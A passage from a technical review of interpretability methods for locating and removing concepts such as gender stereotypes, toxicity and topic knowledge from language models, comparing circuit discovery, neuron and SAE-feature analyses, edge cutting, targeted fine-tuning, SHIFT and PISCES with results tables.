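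Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. The gender task used 986 prompts, split equally between female-stereotyped and male-stereotyped professions. EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's. Circuits found by patching edges one at a time, a slow method, sometimes did better than both.

All of these methods still need a corrupted prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to do without one in *Beyond Patching*. They compute gradients for several paraphrases of the same prompt and look for the directions that the gradients share, on the assumption that differences in wording will mostly cancel out. They then rank heads and MLP matrices by how much each contributes to the shared directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, this did about as well as the EAP methods or better. For removing a stereotype, though,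 contrasting two prompts has the advantage of letting the researcher specify which difference matters.

### Faithfulness and minimality

A list of high-scoring edges is only a candidate circuit. To test it, Hanna and colleagues run the model on "The nurse said that" while every edge outside the circuit carries its value from "The man said that". They then compute

faithfulness = (c − b′) / (b − b′)

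where b is the full model's logit difference on the clean prompts, b′ is its difference on the corrupted prompts, and c is the circuit's. With the earlier values of 2 and −3, a circuit that scores 1.5 has a faithfulness of (1.5 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 0.9.

A useful circuit has to be small as well as faithful, since the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself. A circuit is minimal if no smaller subgraph is as faithful. Nobody can check every subgraph of a graph with 32,491 edges, so Hanna and colleagues aimed for a circuit with 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance. They added edges by greedy search, then discarded any node left with no inputs or no outputs.

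Hanna and colleagues found that two circuits can share most of their nodes and still differ in faithfulness, so counting the nodes a new circuit shares with a previously studied one is not a good way to judge it.

A more serious limitation for concept removal is that faithfulness shows only that a circuit is sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives when the rest of the model is corrupted. Removal requires a circuit that is necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it. If a model has two routes from "nurse" to "she" and either is enough, a circuit containing only one of them can be faithful, but deleting it will leave the other route intact. Researchers therefore have to test necessity separately, by switching off the circuit and leaving everything else on.

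### Heads, edges, neurons, features and weights

Heads and whole MLPs are coarse units. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small contains 3,072 neurons, and switching them all off to remove gender would also remove a lot of other information. Blocking an edge is more selective, because it stops a head's output from reaching one destination without affecting what the head sends elsewhere. But an edge carries the head's entire output, including any information unrelated to gender.

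Neurons and SAE features divide that output into smaller pieces. SAE features are easier to label than many neurons, which is why Marks and colleagues built their circuits from them. But an SAE only approximates the model's vectors. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model's residual stream made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit of SAE features usually involves several layers, so the errors can add up.

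SAEs may also be unnecessary for keeping circuits small. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Neurons are already part of the model, so deleting one involves no approximation.

The smallest possible unit is a single weight, but few individual weights in an ordinary language model have a function that anyone can currently describe. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to identify those places. They then restored the weight only where the program said it mattered. They counted the weight as interpretable if this undid at least 75% of the damage on new text, while restoring the weight everywhere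 else undid at most 25%. Only 0.4% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Pythia-70M passed reliably, as did 1.5% of those from a small model trained on simple stories. In two models that researchers had trained to have few nonzero weights, 15% and 9.6% passed.

### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Researchers turned to SAEs because some neurons seem to mix concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept across several neurons, so each neuron mixes several concepts. If so, deleting a neuron that carries gender would usually damage something unrelated.

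In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce some of the early examples. Preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative half of a neuron's range) have one main function, and about 7% have two related functions.

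On this view, a neuron that seems to mix concepts has usually just extended its original concept. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one function and on the cutoff for weak activations.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Goodfire, reports experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few specialised MLPs out of many. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those MLPs raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one function, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some mixed unrelated concepts.

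More recent work from Anthropic's fellows programme mostly supports Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, and it adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

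In 2026, then, the two companies disagree less with each other than with the view Anthropic published in 2023. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a way to keep part of that older view. Linsefors expects models to store overlapping concepts in the residual stream, where space is limited, but not in MLP neurons, where overlap would create too much noise. If so, deleting a neuron might cause less interference than deleting a direction from the residual stream, as a linear eraser does. The argument is mostly theoretical, and nobody has tested it by comparing the two kinds of deletion on gender.

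Even if each neuron has a clear function, a model may need a great many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the Goodfire test on 23 open models, keeping only the neurons needed to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000, even though the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The test did not examine the claim that 90% of poles have one main function. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

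A neuron may be the wrong one to delete even if it has one clear function. For example, a neuron might raise the probability of "she" whenever the text seems to be about a woman. Deleting it would affect predictions based on factual gender as well as those based on stereotypes. This would explain the damage to factual predictions that Veloso and Schütze found.

### Is gender localized?

The search for gender inside language models began with causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues applied to GPT-2 in 2020. This method measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the cause is a word in the prompt, the effect is the pronoun the model predicts, and the intermediate step is a neuron or an attention head. Patching that component alone measures its share of the effect. According to Chandna and colleagues, this work traced GPT-2's gender bias to a small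 subset of its neurons and heads. Chintam and colleagues later used circuit discovery to decide which parts of a model to edit.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the search with EAP on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2. They inserted 320 professions into two templates, which for "doctor" read "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised". They measured bias as the total probability of male words among the model's ten most likely next words. They also studied nationality bias, using prompts such as "Afghan people are so".

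They conclude that both kinds of bias are localized, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. The bias measure fell by 90% only after they ablated "40% of the top edges" in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large. They don't say whether these are percentages of all edges or of a shorter list. If they mean all edges, they ablated about 13,000 in GPT-2 Small. In Llama 2, they identify layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31 as important, which is 14 of the model's 32 layers. The bias measure would also fall if a damaged model stopped predicting gendered words.

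Chandna and colleagues also tried editing fewer edges. They fed corrupted values into the highest-scoring edges, then tested how well the models could judge whether sentences are grammatical and recognise names. Each range in the table covers the two gender sentences, and every change is a decrease.

| Model | Edges corrupted | Share of all edges | Gender bias | Grammar score | Name score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
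| GPT-2 Small | 400 | 1.2% | 20–22% | 0.7–2.6% | 2.7–2.8% |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,000 | 0.12% | 1–3% | 6–10% | 0.2–1.2% |
| Llama 2 | 3,000 | 0.19% | 25–29% | 6–7% | 4–6% |

In GPT-2 Small and Llama 2, a very small share of the edges accounts for a fifth or more of the gender bias, so the bias is far from evenly spread. But corrupting those edges leaves most of the bias in place. In GPT-2 Large, the edit hurt the grammar score more than it reduced the bias. Chandna and colleagues attribute the damage to edges that several tasks share. They report no comparison with corrupting the same number of random edges, so some of the damage may come from corrupting edges in general.

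The important edges can also change with a prompt's wording or with fine-tuning. For nationality bias, the top edges for "Afghan people are so" had little in common with those for "As expected, Afghan people are so". The top edges for gender were more stable, with substantial overlap between the sentences about the mistake and the miracle. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare changed the top edges for nationality but not the bias itself. Chandna and colleagues show this effect of fine-tuning only for nationality, which is a reason to recheck a gender circuit after fine-tuning but doesn't show that the circuit will have changed.

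An informal experiment on GPT-2 Small suggests that the circuit carrying gender can depend on how a text conveys it. The experiment used 20 prompts with gendered names, such as "Alice gave Bob the book because", and 20 that stated the gender, such as "Alex, who is female, gave Jordan the book because". Activation patching on the first set identified five attention heads. Setting their outputs to zero lowered the average logit difference in favour of the correct pronoun from +0.107 to −0.038 on those prompts. On the prompts that stated the gender, the same edit slightly strengthened the preference for the correct pronoun.

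Patching also picked out a partly different set of heads for the stated-gender prompts, but zeroing those did not weaken the preference either. The experiment therefore never found the route that the model uses when a text states someone's gender. The reversal rests on only twenty prompts and is small, since a difference of 0.107 makes the correct pronoun only about 11% more likely than the wrong one. If the pattern holds in larger tests, deleting a circuit found with names like Alice and Bob could leave another route to gendered pronouns intact.

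### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can also train a model to have simpler circuits, rather than untangling an ordinary one. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of the weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many entries.

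Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they attached an on-off switch to every neuron, attention channel, and point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A part that was switched off output its average value. They adjusted the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of parts left on.

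At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string.

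Switching off the few parts of these circuits severely damaged performance, so the circuits were also necessary. One of them tracks nested lists by averaging a bracket signal over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model did make mistakes on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that the circuit describes something the model really does.

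Gao and colleagues call weight-sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Early results suggest that one could train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations. None of the 20 Python tasks involves gender, so the 16-fold figure can't be used to predict how compact a gender circuit would be.

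### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

A later replication applied the same approach to gender, using small models trained on simple stories. It confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits for predicting pronouns. In one sparse model, about 10 nodes were enough to predict "he" or "she" after a short clause about a named person.

The replication then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word more than 95% of the time, even though the model would not have learned this rule in training. A search that can switch so many parts on and off can find a combination that gives the desired answer by accident.

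Another test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the model should continue with "her". The search used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. Of 100 searches from different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right. Editing such a circuit would target a shortcut that the search had created.

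The choice of ablation may be part of the problem. Gao and colleagues switched parts off by replacing them with their averages, but the replication set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Making circuits as small as possible can therefore make them less accurate descriptions of the model.

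Comparisons between circuits have a similar weakness. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then tested whether both kinds used the same circuit. The ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped heavily, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which to include. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

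Chandna and colleagues also used the overlap between top-ranked edges to compare models before and after fine-tuning. Some of the differences they saw may come from small changes in the ranking of edges with similar scores. A more direct test would be to ablate the original edges in the fine-tuned model and measure how much of the bias remains.

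## Editing a circuit to remove a concept

Once researchers have found the components that carry a concept, they can cut the connections between them, retrain them, switch off SAE features while the model runs, or rewrite the weights that produce those features. The main experiments had different targets, from toxic language to knowledge of baseball, so comparing their results isn't enough to rank the four methods.

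### Cutting edges

A faithful circuit may be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, so a model can still produce the behaviour by another route after the circuit is deleted. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, therefore look directly for a small set of edges whose removal disables the behaviour. They describe circuit discovery as finding a path from input to output, and their method as finding a cut across all such paths.

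They tried to stop GPT-2 Small from writing toxic text. Their graph of the model has 11,611 edges, fewer than the 32,491 that Hanna and colleagues counted, because they give each attention head one input instead of three. Every edge has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the component at its far end receives

w · v + (1 − w) · μ

where v is the value the edge normally carries and μ is a fixed substitute, either zero or the average value. All the weights start at 1, which leaves the model unedited. Training then adjusts them to reduce

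L(ordinary text) − α · L(toxic text) + λ · (penalty for cutting edges)

where L is the model's loss. With α = 0.2, a rise in loss on toxic text earns a fifth of what the same rise on ordinary text costs. The penalty's weight λ grows during training, so the search first finds cuts that work and then drops the ones it can do without. At the end, Li and colleagues round every w to 0 or 1.

The ordinary text was 10,000 samples of web pages, and the toxic text came from a 4chan message board. Fine-tuning on the same objective can adjust every weight in the model, so the model might memorise the toxic examples and do badly only on those examples. A search that can only switch 11,611 edges on or off has much less capacity to memorise them.

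The table compares two cuts against two fine-tuning methods. Joint fine-tuning trains the whole model on the first two terms of the objective. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model to imitate toxic text, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model's weights. Toxicity is an automatic classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for the model's continuations of toxic prompts. The "worst prompts" are those where the original model scored above 0.9.

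| Model | Toxicity | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on web text | Loss on web text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.95 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.36 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.82 | 4.24 | 7.40 |
| 12 edges set to zero | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.03 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 edges set to average | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.90 | 4.18 | 4.52 |

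Judged by the text the model generates, cutting 12 edges was more precise than task arithmetic because it removed more toxicity and did less damage. The comparison with joint fine-tuning is less clear. Fine-tuning eliminated nearly all toxic continuations but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text that follows a toxic passage. Cutting the edges avoided that problem but left more than half of the toxicity in place.

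Li and colleagues define removal as high loss on the unwanted text, and neither set of cuts achieved that. Loss on toxic text rose by less than 0.1 after 12 cuts and fell slightly after 84. The edited models produced less toxic text but could still predict it about as well as before. The cuts also leave the model's weights unchanged, so they are as easy to undo as an activation eraser.

### Fine-tuning only the located components

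Cutting an edge takes information away from later components, while fine-tuning changes what a component contributes and needs no further intervention when the model runs. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) combined fine-tuning with a search for the attention heads that carry gender stereotypes in GPT-2 Small.

They built 5,083 sentences from 17 templates and 299 professions, such as "The nurse said that". Each had a partner in which "man" or "woman" replaced the profession, whichever went against the stereotype. They then searched for important heads in three ways:

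- Causal mediation analysis patches one head at a time. They kept the ten heads that most changed the ratio between the probabilities of the two pronouns.
- Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) tests the model's edges in turn and discards those that the pronoun preference does not need. They took the heads that remained in the circuit.
- DiffMask+, their own method, trains a mask over all the heads at once. It rewards a large change in the pronoun and penalises both the number of heads and any change in the model's other predictions.

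Five heads appeared in all three selections, and most of the selected heads were in the last four layers. Vig and colleagues had earlier found gender-related heads in the middle layers, but they used sentences in which the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the choice of dataset explains the difference.

They then fine-tuned different parts of GPT-2 on natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They measured bias with three tests. CrowS-Pairs compares more and less stereotyped versions of a sentence, WinoBias uses sentences with two occupations and one pronoun, and Professions reuses the sentences from the search. The table shows percentage changes from the original model, averaged over five runs, and a positive number is always an improvement.

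| Part retrained | Perplexity | Grammar | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −44.2 | −3.9 | −1.4 | +4.6 | +2.3 |
| Last four attention layers | −12.6 | −3.4 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.2 |
| Ten random heads | −17.0 | −3.0 | −0.2 | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | −16.6 | −3.0 | +3.5 | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | −17.5 | −2.4 | +4.8 | +0.9 | +2.9 |

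Retraining the located heads raised perplexity much less than retraining the whole model, but so did retraining ten random heads. The smaller increase therefore came from leaving most of the model unchanged. The search contributed a modest improvement on CrowS-Pairs that no other kind of fine-tuning produced. With the DiffMask+ heads, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 55% of pairs, down from 58%, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

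On the other two bias tests, retraining all of the last four attention layers did better than targeting only the located heads, and it also did less damage to perplexity. Knowing roughly which layers matter was more useful on these tests than knowing which ten heads do. Chintam and colleagues also cite research on editing facts, which found that the locations identified by causal tracing did not predict which edits would succeed.

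The only test relevant to factual gender showed no sign of harm. This part of the grammar benchmark checks whether reflexive pronouns such as "herself" agree in gender with the word they refer to, and editing the located heads changed scores by 0.2% or less.

Chintam and colleagues leave a comparison with LEACE to future work. They prefer fine-tuning because an activation eraser has to intervene every time the model runs, and because it is not obvious where to apply it, since few people would want to remove gender from every word of the input.

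### Switching off SAE features: SHIFT

A whole attention head is still a large component to retrain just to remove one concept. SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced along with their feature circuits, edits individual SAE features instead. Their results on subject-verb agreement suggested that such features would be good targets. Ablating a few features from a circuit eliminated a model's ability to choose between "is" and "are", while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Google's Gemma-2-2B.

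SHIFT is meant for cases where the training data cannot separate the concept one wants from the concept one doesn't. Their harder version of Bias in Bios, with only male professors and female nurses to train on, is such a case. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the circuit of SAE features that the classifier relies on for these biographies.
2. Have a person look at each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the profession.
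3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier's final layer on the same biased data.

An SAE writes an internal vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each v is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the SAE fails to capture. SHIFT keeps ε. Setting f₁ to zero subtracts f₁v₁ from the vector and changes nothing else at that point, so the edit avoids the damage that comes from replacing a model's vectors with an SAE's imperfect copy.

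To find the circuit, Marks and colleagues estimate, for each feature, how much the classifier's loss would change if that feature were set to zero. Like EAP-IG, they average the slope of the loss over ten steps between the feature's actual value and zero. They add up the effects over all the words in a biography, average over biographies, and keep the features whose effect exceeds a threshold. This leaves 67 features for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B.

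The person judging a feature sees the passages from a general text collection that activate it most and the words whose probability it affects. Many features in Pythia's circuit respond to gendered pronouns or names. A few respond to words about nursing or passages about science and academic life. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features irrelevant to profession and ablated them.

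They tested the result on the same balanced set as the original classifier. The table again gives the share of answers that match the person's profession and the share that match their gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. On this set, an unbiased classifier would score about 50% on gender. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

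| Condition | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Neurons, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Features, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
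| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data with correct profession labels, so its scores are roughly the best one could hope for. SHIFT with retraining came within three percentage points of the oracle on every measure in both models, without using any balanced data. The edit clearly worked as a way to stop this classifier from relying on gender.

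In Gemma, though, the ablation by itself did a lot of damage. Since the four groups are about equal in size, one can work out where the errors fell. Let a be the accuracy for male professors and female nurses, whose gender and profession suggest the same answer, and b the accuracy for female professors and male nurses. Then

profession = (a + b)/2 and gender = (a + 1 − b)/2

For the original Gemma classifier, this gives a ≈ 99.6% and b ≈ 35.8%. After SHIFT, a fell to about 77.5% and b rose to about 74.5%. The classifier now treated men and women almost alike, but it made many more mistakes about the people it used to get right. Its accuracy was 50% for either female professors or male nurses, and therefore near 99% for the other group, so it had probably started to favour one profession. Retraining the final layer can correct that kind of preference, which would explain why it helped so much.

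The scores measure only the classifier, not how well the edited Pythia or Gemma would continue a text or whether it would still write "she" after "sister". SHIFT didn't have to separate factual from stereotypical gender, because a profession classifier needs neither.

### How much credit does the circuit deserve?

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with ablating the same number of random features, but most SAE features are inactive on any given text, and setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing. In their Pythia SAEs, only 12% to 45% of the features, depending on the layer, were active at least once in a batch of 512 words or word pieces. The comparison shows that the choice of features matters, but changing the vectors in random directions by as much as SHIFT did would have been a harder test.

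*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, raises several other objections. One is that, in the neuron comparison, Marks and colleagues set features to zero but set neurons to their average values, so the gap between their results may come partly from the type of ablation.

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" to mean single entries of the residual stream and of attention outputs, as well as neurons inside MLPs. They gave up on a version of SHIFT in which a person judges neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them. The later work from Goodfire and Anthropic found that most neurons inside MLPs have one main function. This doesn't contradict what Marks and colleagues saw, because their neurons weren't limited to MLPs, but it suggests that SHIFT with MLP neurons would be worth trying.

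Shi and colleagues also point out that the concept bottleneck did better than SHIFT on Gemma, with a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% compared with 50.0%. The concept bottleneck measures how closely the model's vector for a biography matches each of 20 directions for hand-picked keywords, then trains a new classifier on those 20 numbers, without editing the model. Because it uses a newly trained classifier, the fairer comparison is with SHIFT after retraining, which reached 92.9% on Gemma and also beat the concept bottleneck on Pythia.

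For a comparison with linear erasure, their most serious objection is that Marks and colleagues did not test a gender direction learned from labels. The reason for the omission is that the labels for gender and profession are identical in the biased training set. LEACE removes whatever covaries with the label, so an eraser fitted to this set would also make the professions indistinguishable. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for situations where no available labels distinguish the two concepts.

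But such labels are easy to find for gender. One could fit an eraser to biographies of surgeons, teachers and lawyers, then apply it to those of professors and nurses. SHIFT also relied on outside knowledge, because a person who already knew what gender and profession were had to read passages from a general text collection. Besides the oracle, two of the methods compared with SHIFT used the balanced labels to choose what to ablate. An eraser fitted with the same labels would have been a natural addition, and without it the experiment cannot show that SHIFT is more precise than linear erasure.

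A follow-up whose title promises such a test does not include one. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, cite INLP, RLACE and LEACE but score none of them, because their aim was to compare SAEs with one another. They replaced the human judge with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scored each feature by

(v · p) × (average activity on one class − average activity on the other)

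where v is the feature's direction and p is the list of weights in a linear classifier. A feature scores highly if the classifier is sensitive to its direction and it is more active for one class than for the other. Agreement between the model's judgements of gender features and human labels was only moderate (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so "a person marks the gender features" is a less exact instruction than it sounds.

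Their results for Pythia-70M raise doubts about how much SHIFT needs a circuit. The table shows profession accuracy on balanced data after ablating gender features in different places. "Standard" SAEs are the kind Marks and colleagues used. A TopK SAE is a later design that allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once.

| Where the gender features were ablated | Profession accuracy |
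|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Standard SAEs, word embeddings and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Standard SAEs, layers 0–4 only | 84% |
| Standard SAE, word embeddings only | 86% |
| One TopK SAE, residual stream after layer 4 | 90% |

A word embedding is a token's starting vector, which depends only on the token. Editing the embeddings worked nearly as well as editing the whole circuit, so most of the benefit could be obtained by changing how the model represents individual words such as "she". This is similar to deleting gendered words from the biographies before giving them to the model.

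The best result came from editing the network at a single point, directly before the classifier, which hardly counts as circuit editing. The edit subtracts several directions from the residual stream at one layer, as a linear eraser does, except that a nonlinear SAE determines how much of each direction to subtract. For this task at least, using better features helped more than tracing features through several layers.

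On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that their classifiers relied mainly on profession, so they reversed the experiment and removed profession to improve the prediction of gender. With the best SAE, gender accuracy for professors and nurses rose from 64% to 83%, while profession accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the Gemma classifier had relied mainly on gender, so the Gemma scores from the two experiments measure the removal of different concepts. Which concept such a classifier picks up depends on training details. For example, a larger batch size almost eliminated the use of gender.

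### Finding better features and suppressing them less bluntly

SHIFT can delete only what the SAE has learned to represent. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to improve the SAEs by fine-tuning them on relevant text. They used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar writing from Pythia's training data. At a fixed activation threshold, the fine-tuned SAEs had 908 active features, compared with 602 for the general ones.

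Replacing the general SAEs with the specialised ones raised worst-group accuracy in Pythia-70M from 76.0% to 88.5%, and profession accuracy from 88.5% to 90.2%. However, Muhamed and colleagues used balanced labels to choose which features to ablate, and tried ablating between 1 and 200. Their figures for the general SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained by choosing features by human judgement. If these are the same results, part of the improvement may come from the better-informed choice of features. Retraining the final layer also removed most of the difference, leaving worst-group accuracy at 89.5% for the specialised SAEs and 89.0% for the general ones.

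Another of their experiments shows the effect of missing features more clearly. When they kept only an eighth of the features in each general SAE, SHIFT's worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6%, and retraining the final layer raised it only to 57.1%. When they fine-tuned the reduced SAEs on the retrieved text before applying SHIFT, accuracy reached 78.8%, or 88.5% with retraining. A circuit edit can therefore fail because the SAE lacks the relevant features, even if the model represents the concept clearly.

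Setting a feature to zero also ignores how active it was. A neuron or feature may respond to several concepts, but typically with a different strength for each. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) proposes estimating from an activation's value how likely the target concept is to be present, then suppressing the activation in proportion to that probability. This reduces values that are also common for other concepts by less.

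Suppressing a feature over only part of its activation range might help remove stereotypical gender while keeping factual gender. If a feature were strongly active for "sister" and weakly active for "nurse", one could suppress only the weak activations. This would not work if both kinds of gender produced the same activations, which would have to be checked for each model.

### Rewriting the weights: PISCES

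SHIFT, like an activation eraser, leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) also use SAE features to decide what to change, but their method, PISCES, edits the weights.

It relies on the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum,

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and vᵢ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream whenever it is active. The vectors vᵢ are rows of a weight matrix. Since the output is a sum of these vectors, an SAE trained on MLP outputs can also break down each vector into features. A neuron's vector might turn out to contain a large amount of a "baseball" feature and smaller amounts of several others.

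To remove baseball, PISCES proceeds as follows:

1. Multiply each feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into word scores. This shows which words the feature makes more or less likely. Keep the features whose highest- or lowest-scoring words are mostly about baseball, and check them by hand.
2. Break down every neuron's vector into features, and record the largest amount of each baseball feature that any vector contains. Call this m.
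3. Select the vectors that contain at least τ · m of the feature, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1.
4. In those vectors, set the amount of the feature to −μ · m, where μ controls the strength of the edit.
5. Convert the edited features back into vectors and write these into the model in place of the old ones.

Suppose m is 4, τ is 0.5 and μ is 1. A neuron whose vector contains 3 units of the baseball feature passes the threshold of 2, so PISCES changes the 3 to −4. The neuron used to make "pitcher" more likely and now makes that word less likely. PISCES therefore pushes the model away from the concept instead of only deleting it. This helps keep the model from talking about baseball, but it would work less well for making the concept unreadable, because a probe can learn to read a negative value as easily as a positive one.

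Unlike SHIFT, PISCES replaces the selected vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, which introduces some reconstruction error. It therefore edits only the vectors that contain a lot of the concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that editing all the vectors could harm the model's other abilities.

The experiments compared PISCES with four other methods for removing eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. RMU and ELM fine-tune the model to suppress a topic, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite individual facts in the weights. The experiments used 100 trials per method to find the best settings for each concept and model.

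Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured removal by the model's accuracy on 50 questions about the concept. To check for damage to related knowledge, they asked about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after removing Harry Potter. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. To test robustness, they fine-tuned the edited model on the concept's Wikipedia article, leaving out any passage that answered a test question. If the model could then answer the questions again, it must have kept some of the knowledge. Scores in the table are percentages of the original model's score.

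| Model | Method | Concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Concept after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
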